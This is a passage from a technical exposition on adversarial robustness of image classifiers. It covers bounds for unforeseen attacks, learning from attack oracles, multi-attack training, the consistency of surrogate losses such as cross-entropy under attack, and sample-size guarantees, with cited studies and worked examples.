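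Redundant features can protect a model from an attack that training left out. Suppose the lettering on the sign also equals the label. A majority vote of colour, shape and lettering then withstands any attack on a single feature, including the omitted reshaping. But the shape classifier and the majority vote both have a training loss of 0, so the training objective doesn't favour the vote. A model may therefore withstand an omitted attack by luck, or because of some tendency of the training algorithm that the guarantee doesn't cover.

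### An assumption that restores a bound

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, give a bound for the case where the true attack set S⁺ contains the training set S. They split a network into a feature extractor F, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final classifier that acts on those numbers. The variation of F over an attack set is the average, over images, of the largest difference between the features of two allowed alterations:

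variation(S⁺) = E [ max over x₁, x₂ in S⁺(x) of ‖F(x₁) − F(x₂)‖ ]

If the loss changes by at most C per unit of change in the features, then

W⁺(θ) ≤ W(θ) + C · variation(S⁺)

The proof uses the fact that S⁺(x) contains the unaltered image x. The features of x and of the most damaging alteration in S⁺(x) therefore differ by at most the maximum in the formula. The loss at x is at most the maximum loss over S(x). Averaging over images gives the bound.

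The defender can't compute variation(S⁺) without knowing S⁺, so Dai and colleagues assume that an expansion function exists. This is an increasing function s, with s(0) = 0 and no jump at zero, such that variation(S⁺) ≤ s(variation(S)) for every feature extractor the defender might use. Keeping the variation small over the known attacks then also keeps it small over the unknown ones.

They prove that no expansion function exists in general if S contains only the unaltered image, because the variation over S is then zero for every F. The road sign example has no expansion function for a similar reason, since a feature extractor that outputs the sign's shape has zero variation under repainting but a variation of 2 once reshaping is possible.

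They also prove that a linear expansion function exists for certain linear feature extractors when both sets are norm balls. A norm ball contains every change up to a given size, usually measured by the largest change to any pixel value (ℓ∞), the Euclidean length (ℓ2) or the sum of the absolute changes (ℓ1). Suppose the defender trains on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and the attacker can also change every pixel value by up to 8/255. The Euclidean length of such a change is at most √3,072 × 8/255, or 1.74. The variation of a linear extractor grows in proportion to the radius, so it rises by a factor of at most 3.5. The result holds because a ball contains small changes in every direction, whereas repainting changes the input in only one.

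The assumption is a conjecture for deep networks. Dai and colleagues measured the variation of 315 saved networks for each of two training attacks, and in each comparison a line with a fairly small slope lay above all the points. Another network could still fall above the line, and they made these comparisons only between norm balls. They also say that their bounds can be quite loose and may predict the real loss badly.

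### Learning from an attack oracle

A defender can gather evidence about the true attack set instead of assuming how it relates to the one used in training. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, study a defender who knows nothing about the attack set in advance but can query an attack.

A perfect attack oracle takes a classifier and a labelled input, and either returns an allowed alteration that causes an error or confirms that none exists. The threshold example from the previous section, with data at 0 (label −1) and 20 (label +1), shows how such an oracle helps. Suppose the attacker can change the brightness by up to 9, but the defender doesn't know this limit.

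1. The defender tries a threshold of 5. The oracle returns the input 0 altered to 7, which the classifier wrongly labels +1, so the threshold must be above 7.
2. The defender tries 14. The oracle returns the input 20 altered to 12, so the threshold must be at most 12.
3. The defender tries 10, and the oracle confirms that it is robust on both inputs.

The defender never learned that the budget was 9. Montasser and colleagues' simplest method works the same way for any class of classifiers. It cycles through the training examples, correcting the classifier whenever the oracle finds an attack that fools it, until a full pass produces no new errors. The number of corrections is at most the Littlestone dimension L of the class, which is the most mistakes that the best learner can be forced to make when examples arrive one at a time and some classifier in the class fits them all. A class of n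 thresholds has L = log₂ n, so 256 thresholds need at most eight corrections.

In the table, ξ is again the permitted excess error, v is the VC dimension, and v* is the dual VC dimension, which can be exponentially larger than v. The table omits constants, logarithmic factors and the probability of failure.

| Access to the attack | What the method guarantees | Examples | Calls to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
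| Perfect oracle, simplest method | Worst-case error of at most ξ | L/ξ | L²/ξ |
| Perfect oracle, fewer examples | Worst-case error of at most ξ | v·v*²/ξ | 2^O(v²·v*²)·L + v·v*²/ξ |
| Perfect oracle, no error-free classifier | At most twice the lowest worst-case error, plus ξ | L/ξ² | L²/ξ⁴ |
| Imperfect attack | Error of at most ξ under that attack | L/ξ | L/ξ |

All rows except the third assume that some classifier in the class makes no errors under attack. The factor of 2 in the third row can be removed, but the number of calls in Montasser and colleagues' method then grows exponentially with the number of examples.

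With a perfect oracle, the guarantee holds against every attacker who stays inside the true attack set, however that attacker searches. The number of oracle calls the defender needs depends on L. Montasser and colleagues prove that learning thresholds requires a number of calls proportional to L, even if the defender knows the data distribution exactly. For any class, the required number of calls grows without limit as L does. Thresholds on a continuous line have infinite L, so the defender can't learn them from a perfect oracle alone.

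The larger problem is that whoever builds such an oracle must program the attack set into it, and so needs the knowledge that the defender lacks. It is also generally intractable to confirm that no allowed alteration of an image fools a large network.

An imperfect attack, such as PGD, may miss an error. The method for this case corrects the classifier whenever the attack breaks it and outputs one that survives a long enough run of attacks. With L = 8, the defender tries at most nine classifiers. A classifier with an error above 5% has at most a 0.95^102 chance, or about 0.5%, of surviving attacks on 102 fresh examples. Over nine classifiers, the chance of accepting a bad one is below 5%, and the procedure uses at most 918 attacked examples.

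But that 5% limits only the attacked loss Ŵ(θ), which is the error under the same attack algorithm, and W(θ) may be far higher. The networks that collapsed in single-step training had high accuracy under FGSM, but PGD made nearly all of their predictions wrong. A stronger search can therefore push the error above 5% without using another kind of alteration.

Montasser and colleagues also consider a defender who keeps learning after release. Whenever an attack succeeds, the defender sees the altered input and its correct label, and updates the classifier. If some classifier in the class withstands every attack, the total number of successful attacks is at most L, even if attackers change their methods. With 256 thresholds, at most eight attacks succeed. This is the only one of their guarantees that covers attacks nobody had thought of at release, and it requires the defender to notice each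 successful attack and be able to tolerate the harm it does.

### Choosing from a list of possible attack sets

Assuming that the defender knows nothing about the attack is extreme. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets* (Lechner, Pathak and Urner, 2023) instead assumes that the defender has a list of candidate attack sets and knows that the true one is on it.

The easiest lists are nested, meaning each set contains the ones before it, as with balls of increasing radius. If some classifier withstands the true attack set without error, examples alone are enough. The defender finds the largest set on the list for which some classifier makes no errors on the sample, and trains for that set. The true set also allows an error-free classifier, so it can't be larger than the one the defender chose. With data at 0 and 20 and whole-number budgets, the largest such budget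 is 9, and a threshold of 10 or 11 withstands that budget and every smaller one. A defender who trained for a budget of exactly 8 could choose a threshold that makes no errors at 8 but many at 9. The proven sample size is proportional to v·2^v/ξ, so it depends on the VC dimension and no longer on L.

Outside this case, Lechner and colleagues prove a series of impossibility results, each for a class with a VC dimension of only 1.

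- A nested list is not enough if every classifier makes some errors. Suppose model A has a worst-case error of 10% for the small attack set and 60% for the large one, while model B has 30% for both. Examples of unaltered data can't reveal which set is real, and either choice may be at least 20 points worse than the best.
- Two nested families are too many for a defender with examples alone, even if an error-free classifier exists for each set. The road signs illustrate this. If the list contains repainting and reshaping, each has a perfect classifier, but the unaltered signs are the same in both cases.
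- With a rich enough list, even a perfect oracle doesn't help. In their example, half of the data are at −3 with one label and half at 3 with the other. The attacker can move the left-hand points by up to a and the right-hand points by up to b. If the two ranges together just fill the gap of 6, only one threshold works, and any other has an error of 50%. A finite number of queries can't pin down one real number.

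A perfect oracle resolves the two milder cases. For the road signs, the defender needs only one query, which asks the oracle to break the shape classifier. More generally, if the list consists of k nested families and an error-free classifier exists, the defender can learn one classifier per family and use the oracle to choose among them. Balls of unknown radius in one of four norms form such a list with k = 4. The failure in the last example depends on brightness having infinite precision. If brightness took 256 values, the defender could find the right threshold in about eight steps by repeatedly halving the range of possible thresholds.

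Lechner and colleagues' other remedy is to let the classifier abstain. They count an abstention as an error on unaltered inputs, but not on altered ones. In the example with points at −3 and 3, the defender trains one classifier assuming that only the left-hand points move, and another assuming that only the right-hand points move. The combined classifier gives a label where the two agree and abstains elsewhere. It never gives a wrong label in this example, whatever a and b are, and the defender needs no oracle. In the road-sign example, the classifier would abstain whenever colour and shape disagree.

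How useful this is depends on how much harm an abstention does. A bank can send an unreadable cheque to a clerk, but if a car's classifier abstains on altered signs, the attacker gets most of what a wrong label would give them. The road-sign classifier also still fails when an attacker alters both features.

A defender who cannot list the possible attacks may still have examples of altered images. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) fits a generative model to such examples and uses the alterations it produces as the attack set. Models trained this way did better on image corruptions like those in the examples and also on other kinds. However, the guarantee covers only the learned set, which may not include attacks unlike any of the examples.

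### Training on several types at once

A defender who can name several types of attack can train on all of them. Suppose there are J types, and W_j(θ) is the worst-case loss when the attacker may use only type j. There are two natural objectives.

- The maximum objective lets the attacker choose the most damaging type separately for each image. It equals the worst-case loss for the union of the attack sets.
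- The average objective is (W₁(θ) + … + W_J(θ))/J, the mean of the losses on the single types.

Tramèr and Boneh studied both in 2019. Maini, Wong and Kolter then built the maximum into the search in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*. Their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), tries a move of every type at each step and keeps the one that raises the loss most. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) instead draws one type at random for each batch, so each batch requires one attack rather than J. If every type is equally likely, this follows the gradient of the average objective.

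If the loss is never negative, the union loss is between the average over the J attack types and J times that average. Minimising the average is therefore like training with an attack search that always finds at least a fraction α = 1/J of the maximum, and the model with the lowest average has a union loss at most J times the lowest possible. This factor can be reached with two attack types. Suppose two models each have a 30% error rate under each attack. The union error is 30% for the model where both attacks break the same images and 60% for the model where they break different images. The averages are equal, so a defender who minimises the average may choose either model.

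An invented example shows what each objective does to the single types.

| Training objective | Error, pixel attack | Error, spatial attack | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel attack only | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Average | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Maximum | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The average objective leaves a high error on the harder attack type in exchange for a low error on the easier one. The maximum objective does 12 points worse on the pixel attack but lowers the union error. If the attack types conflict, neither objective can match a specialist on every type, just as no road-sign classifier gets below 0.5 when the attacker can choose between paint and shape.

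Defences against different types of real attack do seem to conflict. *TaFD* (2026) attributes this to the scale of the changes, since resisting norm-bounded attacks requires a model to ignore fine local changes, while resisting spatial and colour attacks requires it to ignore large, coherent ones.

Researchers measure the result by union accuracy, the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every type of attack. *S2O* (2026) points out that this can't exceed the lowest accuracy on any single type, and it is often well below that. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), which routes each image to one of several specialised subnetworks, reports a union accuracy of 18.2% over the three norms on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, compared with 15.2% for MSD. Its accuracy under ℓ1 attacks alone was 28.4%, so it classified about one image in ten correctly under those attacks but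 incorrectly under at least one other norm. On ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs, union accuracy was 39.7% for Robust CurveMoE and 35.8% for MSD.

### How far robustness carries over

Union training still covers only the attack types on the defender's list. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced an early test using attacks that models were not trained on, and found that the defences of the time gave little robustness to them.

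Dai and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment in 2022. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 against changes of 8/255 per pixel, then let the attacker use an additional type of attack. An image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under both the training attack and the added one. The last column adds recolouring, spatial distortion and two larger norm balls together.

| Network | Training attack only | With recolouring | With spatial distortion | With all |
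|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 44.4% | 44.4% | 7.3% | 4.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 47.5% | 47.5% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| WRN-28-10 | 49.9% | 49.9% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| ResNet-18 with variation penalty | 48.8% | 48.8% | 18.6% | 12.6% |

Recolouring broke only images that the pixel attack had already broken, while spatial distortion broke most of the rest. Among the three ordinary networks, those with higher accuracy under the training attack had lower accuracy once spatial distortion was available, with or without the other added attacks, so a defender who chose the network with the highest accuracy under the training attack would have chosen the one that spatial distortion hurt most. The size of the drop also depends on the data. On ImageNette, a ten-class set of larger photographs, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained in the same way fell only from 49.6% to 34.3% when spatial distortion was available.

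The variation penalty in the last row comes from the bound. It adds the measured variation over the training attack set to the loss. The penalty raised accuracy under all attacks from 2.5% to 12.6% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 82.8% to 72.9%.

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine attack types at 20 strengths each. They scored a model's accuracy under each attack as a percentage of the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on that attack. The highest average score was 67.8, and the highest worst-case score was 3.3.

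The average score is evidence of real transfer to attacks left out of training. A model trained on a single ℓ2 budget, with a million synthetic images added, averaged 65.4 even though its training covered under 3% of the attacks in the test. The worst-case score is lower than guessing would give, since a classifier that always answers "truck" is right on 10% of the images under every attack.

The specialist did at least 30 times better under the same attack, so the 3.3 can't be explained by an attack too strong for any model. But each specialist faces only one type of attack, and nobody has shown that a single model could do well on all of them, so part of the shortfall may come from conflict between types.

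Longer training and extra data, two common ways to improve robustness, raised the average score but not the worst-case score. Longer training on a perceptual attack set lowered the worst-case score, mainly because of elastic distortions, while extra data left it about the same.

Recent results also show that robustness carries over unevenly between attacks. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) started from a robust CIFAR-10 model and measured how training on each of 21 attacks changed robustness to the others. Training on norm-bounded attacks improved robustness to most spatial, colour and similar attacks, but training on most of those reduced robustness to norm-bounded attacks. Overall, the losses outweighed the gains, with a sum of −0.355. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench models on several norms. Their average accuracy across the norms was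 12.3 points below the type of figure that is published, and their accuracy on the worst norm was 23.5 points below it.

### Whether partial transfer counts

These results can be read as good news, because training on one type of attack often helps against others, and an attacker has to work harder to find the exceptions. If attacks were drawn at random from the benchmark's list, the average score would fairly describe how well the defender can expect to do.

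A worst-case guarantee, however, has to hold against an attacker who chooses the type of attack, so the relevant number is the 3.3, and an attack outside the benchmark may do worse. The transfer also varies with the dataset, the network and the direction, so a defender can't measure it on two types and extrapolate to a third. It would support a guarantee only if someone proved an expansion function, or some similar link, for the defender's network. Until then, a defender can state a worst-case figure for the union of the types in the attack set, but the error rate under any other kind of attack has no proven bound below 1.

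## What if the training loss is not the loss that matters?

A defender usually wants few errors but trains on cross-entropy. If the attack set is right and the search always finds the highest cross-entropy in it, the worst-case cross-entropy divided by ln 2 (about 0.693) is an upper limit on the worst-case error rate. But this limit can be far above 1, and the model may still correctly classify the altered images that the search finds.

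### Why training uses cross-entropy

A tiny change to a network's parameters usually changes none of its predicted labels. The number of errors then stays the same, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent can't reduce it. The problem is hard for other methods too, since minimising errors under attack is NP-hard for most classes of models, as *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) notes.

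Cross-entropy is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct label, and it falls smoothly as p rises. The network outputs the label with the highest probability, so when it makes an error, p is at most 1/2 and the cross-entropy is at least ln 2. The error on an image, counted as 0 or 1, is therefore at most the cross-entropy divided by ln 2.

Minimising an upper bound on the error rate helps a defender, because the error rate can't exceed the bound. For example, if the average cross-entropy on unaltered images falls to 0.069, the error rate on them is at most 10%. But an attacker who maximises the bound may not raise the error rate, which can be low even when the bound is high.

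### An attacker who picks the harmless image

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) base their argument on this asymmetry in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. In an example with ten classes, they compare two altered versions of one image.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Highest probability of a wrong class | 0.10 | 0.51 |
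| Cross-entropy | 2.21 | 0.71 |
| Error | No | Yes |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses A, which the model classifies correctly. The defender therefore counts no error, even though the attack set also contains B, which the model misclassifies.

Robey and colleagues conclude that attacks maximising cross-entropy overestimate robustness, and that training on the images these attacks find need not make a model more robust. They say the surrogate loss therefore "voids all guarantees" about the trained classifier.

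The table lists only outputs, but Robey and colleagues also give a working classifier with this flaw. It has two input features, x₁ and x₂, and scores the three classes as −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. At the input (0, −1), the scores are 1, 0 and 0, and the first class is correct. The attacker may move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8.

The highest cross-entropy in the attack set is 0.97, at (0, −0.2). The scores there are 0.2, 0 and 0, so the predicted label is still correct. Moving diagonally to (0.57, −0.43) gives scores of 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, which cause an error, but the cross-entropy is only 0.92. The classifier is linear and the search is exact, so gradient masking can't explain why maximizing cross-entropy misses this error. Cross-entropy is higher at the first point because both wrong classes score only 0.2 below the correct one, whereas at the second point one scores 0.14 above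 it and the other scores 1 below.

### How much of the guarantee survives

Robey and colleagues are right that the attack can return a harmless image, but the guarantee doesn't depend on which image it returns. If any allowed alteration causes an error, the cross-entropy there is at least ln 2, so the maximum over the attack set is also at least ln 2. Averaging over images gives

worst-case error rate ≤ worst-case cross-entropy / ln 2

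*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) proves this inequality for two classes and a general loss, with the loss at a score of zero in place of ln 2. The argument above works for any number of classes. In the ten-class example, the bound is 2.21/0.693 = 3.18, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. A defender who reduces the worst-case cross-entropy to 0.035 has a worst-case error rate of at most about 5%, even if every altered image in training was harmless.

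The number of classes also limits how misleading the attack can be. If a model with K classes gives the correct label a probability below 1/K, some other label must have a higher probability. An exact search for the highest cross-entropy therefore has three possible outcomes.

- If the maximum is below ln 2, no allowed alteration causes an error.
- If it is above ln K, the alteration that the search found causes an error.
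- If it lies between them, the alteration found may be harmless while another causes an error.

The uncertain range runs from 0.69 to 2.30 for ten classes and is empty for two, so with two classes an exact attack on cross-entropy always finds an error if one exists. Robey and colleagues say that the maximum loss can be arbitrarily large even when the attack causes no error, but for cross-entropy this requires the number of classes to grow without limit.

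The bound can be loose even for a very robust model. Suppose the worst attack on every image leaves the correct label with a probability of 0.9. The worst-case cross-entropy is then 0.105, which gives a bound of 15%, but the true error rate is 0. The share of images whose highest cross-entropy is at least ln 2 gives the defender a tighter upper limit on the worst-case error rate. In this example, that share is zero.

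Both limits fail if the search is inexact. Suppose it stops at an alteration where the correct label has probability 0.9, while another alteration lowers that to 0.49. The bound computed from the attack is 0.15 for this image, but the worst-case error is 1. If the average cross-entropy that the attack finds, Ŵ, is at most δ below the true maximum, the error rate is at most (Ŵ + δ)/ln 2, so each unit of δ adds 1.44 to the limit. Using a surrogate loss only loosens the guarantee, but nobody can confirm such a δ for a large network, and without one the guarantee is lost, whichever loss is used.

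### Separate goals for the attacker and the defender

Robey and colleagues' remedy is to give the attacker and the model different objectives. For each wrong label, the attacker searches for the alteration that maximises that label's score minus the correct label's score, then keeps the alteration with the largest difference. If that difference is positive, the model makes an error, and if it is negative, no allowed alteration causes one. Maximising the difference is therefore equivalent to maximising the error count, but unlike the error count, the difference changes smoothly enough for gradient methods.

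The attack, called BETA for "best targeted attack", needs one search per wrong label, or nine for each CIFAR-10 image. In training, the attacker maximises the score difference, while the defender minimises cross-entropy on the images that BETA finds. This makes the problem bilevel, meaning that one optimisation problem contains another with its own objective. Because the two objectives differ, the problem is no longer zero-sum, although the contest over errors that it stands in for still is.

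With an exact search, BETA also gives a tighter guarantee. In the ten-class example, it would choose version B, so the bound would be 0.71/0.693 = 1.03 instead of 3.18. This bound is never looser than the zero-sum bound, because the cross-entropy at any one alteration is at most the maximum.

The method has two theoretical weaknesses. Its gradient search for the largest score difference can still stop at a local maximum that is not the global one, as PGD can. Danskin's theorem also no longer justifies the training step, because the theorem requires an alteration that maximises the same loss the defender minimises. When the parameters change, the alteration BETA selects can also change, and that change alone can raise the cross-entropy.

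### Results on CIFAR-10

Robey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with several methods at a budget of 8/255 and tested each network with five attacks. The table gives each network's lowest accuracy under the five attacks, because no single attack was always the strongest. "Best" means the parameters that did best on held-out images during training, and "last" means the parameters at the end of training. MART, like TRADES, is a variant of adversarial training.

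| Training method | Unaltered images, best | Under attack, best | Under attack, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.6% | 43.3% | 41.0% |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.8% | 44.8% | 41.1% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

With ten steps and the best saved parameters, models trained with BETA were about as robust as those trained with the other methods. BETA's advantage appeared at the end of training, when its accuracy under attack on new images had fallen by only 0.2 points, compared with two to four points for the others. This late fall in accuracy is called robust overfitting.

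Robey and colleagues conclude that the wrong surrogate causes robust overfitting. The experiment supports that explanation but doesn't isolate the surrogate's effect, because BETA also runs nine searches per image while PGD runs one. Training with BETA took considerably longer, and the results don't show how much accuracy varies between runs. Giving PGD nine searches on cross-entropy would separate the effect of the loss from that of the extra searching.

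The same experiments roughly show how many errors a cross-entropy attack misses in practice. The best PGD-trained network had 46.7% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 43.6% under ten-step BETA. The 3.1-point gap includes the benefit of the extra searches. It is large enough to change a ranking, but far smaller than one might expect from the ten-class example.

As a test of trained models, BETA found almost as many errors as AutoAttack on nine leading networks from RobustBench. AutoAttack found more errors on every network, by 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points, but took about five times as long on average. AutoAttack already includes a search that targets one wrong class at a time, so the RobustBench rankings don't depend on cross-entropy attacks alone.

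### Whether the lowest loss gives the fewest errors

The ln 2 bound limits the error rate of a given model, but it doesn't show that minimising cross-entropy produces a good model. If labels are noisy, every model has a substantial cross-entropy, so the bound is high for all of them. Theorists therefore study whether a surrogate loss is consistent, meaning that any sequence of classifiers that brings the worst-case surrogate loss towards its minimum also brings the worst-case error rate towards its minimum.

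The theory mostly concerns two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and losses φ(m) that depend only on the margin m, which is the score times the correct label. With two classes, cross-entropy becomes the logistic loss, φ(m) = ln(1 + e^(−m)). Without an attacker, a convex loss is consistent exactly when it has a negative slope at zero, as the logistic and hinge losses do.

With an attacker, however, no convex loss is consistent for every data distribution, as Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, give a short counterexample in which labels are coin tosses unrelated to the input and the attacker can turn any input into any other.

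The defender's lowest possible worst-case error rate is 0.5, achieved by always giving the same label. The lowest worst-case logistic loss is 0.693, achieved by a score of zero everywhere. Suppose instead that the score is +0.01 at a single point and −0.01 everywhere else. The attacker can always move the input to a point with the wrong sign, so the error rate is 1, the worst possible. But the worst-case loss is only 0.698, and it gets closer to the minimum as the scores shrink. The defender is therefore about 0.005 above the best loss but 0.5 above the best error rate. The ln 2 bound still holds, since 0.698/0.693 is just above 1.

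The conclusion depends on how one counts a score of exactly zero. Meunier and colleagues point out that some earlier papers counted it as an error for both labels. Under that rule, convex losses fail even without an attacker. If a single input is equally likely to have either label, a score of zero minimises the loss but always counts as an error.

Frank and Niles-Weed found the exact condition for consistency under attack. A loss is consistent for every distribution if and only if

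lowest value over m of [φ(m) + φ(−m)]/2 < φ(0)

In other words, when an input's labels are evenly split, a score that favors one label must give a lower average loss than a score of zero. A convex loss can't satisfy this, because its average at scores m and −m is never below its value at zero. A non-convex loss may also fail.

| Loss | φ(0) | Lowest average | Consistent under attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
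| Logistic, ln(1 + e^(−m)) | 0.693 | 0.693 | No |
| Hinge, max(1 − m, 0) | 1 | 1 | No |
| Sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^m) | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Shifted sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(m − 1)) | 0.731 | 0.5 | Yes |
| ρ-margin, min(1, max(1 − m/ρ, 0)) | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |

Meunier and colleagues proposed shifted losses such as the one in the table. They proved a weaker property than consistency, which concerns one input at a time, and left consistency itself as an open question. Frank and Niles-Weed later proved that these losses are consistent. For the ρ-margin loss, they also showed that the worst-case error rate exceeds its minimum by no more than the worst-case loss exceeds its own. If a defender's worst-case loss is within 0.02 of its minimum, the worst-case error rate is therefore also within 0.02 of its minimum.

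The proof is short because the ρ-margin loss is never below the error count, and the two have the same lowest worst-case value. But the ρ-margin loss equals 1 for every negative margin, so its gradient is zero on the images the model gets wrong. This makes it hard to train with, which is why people prefer convex losses.

### When cross-entropy is good enough

Convex losses are inconsistent under attack only for some distributions. Meunier and colleagues proved that if some classifier has a worst-case error rate of zero, every loss that is consistent without an attacker is also consistent with one. This condition holds whenever the two classes are more than 2ε apart. Photographs of different objects are probably that far apart when ε is 8/255 per pixel, though a network may be unable to represent the perfect classifier, or training may not find it.

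For overlapping classes, the answer depends on whether the best classifier under attack is unique. In *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, Frank (2024) proved that, for data with a probability density, a convex loss with a negative slope at zero is consistent exactly when the best classifier is unique. Unique here means that whenever two classifiers are both optimal, any classifier that agrees with them wherever they agree with each other is also optimal.

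Suppose the two classes are equally common and form bell curves of equal width with centres 20 apart. For budgets below 10, the optimal classifier is unique in this sense, and cross-entropy is consistent. From 10 upwards, the attacker can shift both curves to the same place, so always answering "+1" and always answering "−1" are both optimal, with an error rate of 0.5. These two classifiers disagree everywhere, so uniqueness would require every classifier to be optimal, and some are not. A small budget does not guarantee uniqueness in general, because Frank also cites a distribution for which it fails at every positive budget. There is no general method for checking uniqueness in more than one dimension.

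Consistency alone does not determine how close to the minimum the defender must get. For convex losses, Frank's 2025 paper gives rates that depend on how ambiguous the inputs are after an optimal attack. If the probability of the label +1, given the altered input, is always at least 0.25 away from 0.5, then for the logistic loss the excess error rate is at most 20 times the excess loss. If the distance is only 0.05, the factor rises to about 520. A defender within 0.001 of the best worst-case loss is therefore guaranteed to be within 0.02 of the best error rate in the first case, but only within 0.52 in the second.

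It is unknown in general which data distributions satisfy this condition after an attack, and the factors may not be the best possible. When uniqueness holds but some altered inputs are arbitrarily close to evenly split, Frank proves a slower rate that depends on how common such inputs are. All these consistency results assume that the defender knows the full distribution, computes the worst case exactly and can choose any classifier, conditions that no one training a network can meet.

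### When the alteration changes the correct answer

Even a direct count of errors can be wrong, because adversarial training scores the model on x′ against the label of the original x. This is right only if no alteration in the attack set changes the true label.

Suppose an input is a single brightness value, and its true label is +1 if the value is at least 10 and −1 otherwise. Half of the data are at 8 and half at 20, and the attacker can change the brightness by up to 5. The attacker can therefore change an input from 8 to 12, where the correct label is +1, but training still counts +1 as an error.

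| Threshold for "+1" | Worst-case error in training | True worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| 10, the true rule | 0.5 | 0 |
| 14 | 0 | 0.5 |

The defender rejects the true rule and chooses 14, with a promised error rate of zero. An attacker who moves the inputs from 8 to 12 makes the classifier wrong on half of the data. A certificate wouldn't reveal this, since it would only prove that the output stays at −1. Setting the budget too large is therefore safe only if the true label stays the same throughout the larger attack set.

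Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that this happens with trained networks. They made small changes to images that changed the class human labellers assigned, but robust models, some provably robust, kept their original output. They also found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples made models worse on these images.

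Let λ be the share of inputs for which some allowed alteration changes the true label. The training score is off by at most 1 on these inputs and correct on all others, so the payoff error τ is at most λ. The bound for payoff errors then implies that the true worst-case error rate is at most λ above the promised one, and that the chosen model is at most 2λ worse than the best. In the example, λ is 0.5.

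A defender can estimate λ by asking people to label altered images. Random alterations will rarely change a person's label even when a well-chosen one would, so the defender has to search for alterations that do, and will underestimate λ if the search misses any. A similar problem arises when a judge model scores a language model's responses, since a wrong score gives a wrong payoff.

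## How much error comes from estimating losses on a finite sample?

Even when the loss counts the right errors, the defender has to estimate the average loss from a limited number of examples. The error in this estimate is small and has a simple formula if the defender fixes its models and attacks before collecting the data, but it can be very large if the defender trains a model on the same data. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) describes a CIFAR-10 network with about 96% accuracy under attack on its training images and only 47% on new ones.

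### How many trials a finite game needs

Suppose every payoff is an average of outcomes between 0 and 1, and the defender estimates it from n independent trials. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that one estimate is off by more than τ is at most 2e^(−2nτ²). With M payoffs, the probability that at least one is off by more than τ is at most M times as large, a step known as the union bound. Setting the result equal to an acceptable failure probability ω gives the number of trials per payoff:

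n = ln(2M/ω) / (2τ²)

For 100 payoffs, τ = 0.02 and ω = 0.05, this is 8.294/0.0008, or about 10,400. With probability at least 95%, the defender's promised loss is then at most 0.02 too low, and its mixture is at most 0.04 worse than the best one in the table.

| Payoffs | Accuracy τ | Failure probability ω | Trials per payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 10,368 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 41,471 |
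| 100 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 15,258 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 21,881 |

Halving the error tolerance τ quadruples the number of trials needed per payoff, while making the table 10,000 times larger only about doubles it. The union bound doesn't require the errors of different payoffs to be independent, so the same 10,368 labelled images can be used for all 100 pairings of ten classifiers with ten attacks. A simulated game usually needs separate runs for each pairing, or about a million runs in total.

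More trials reduce only random error. Wellman and colleagues point out that a simulator may only approximate the real game, in which case extra runs bring the estimate closer to the simulator's payoff rather than the true one.

The formula also requires the defender to fix the models before drawing the sample, because a network that has memorised its training images makes no errors on them, even if it makes many on other images.

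### Bounding every model at once

Training chooses from infinitely many models, so the union bound no longer helps. Let Wₙ(θ) be the average worst-case loss of model θ on n training examples. The largest gap between Wₙ(θ) and W(θ) over all models in the class now takes the place of τ. Yin and colleagues bound it for losses between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − ω, every model in the class satisfies

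W(θ) ≤ Wₙ(θ) + 2R + 3√(ln(2/ω)/(2n))

R, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the class can fit random noise. To compute it, we assign each training example +1 or −1 by coin toss, multiply each worst-case loss by its example's sign, and find the model with the highest average product. R is the mean of that highest average over all possible sign assignments. A class containing a single model has R = 0. A class that can produce every pattern of right and wrong answers has R = 0.5, so 2R = 1 and the bound is useless.

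With 50,000 examples and ω = 0.05, the last term is only 0.018, so the guarantee depends almost entirely on R.

### What the dimension and the budget add

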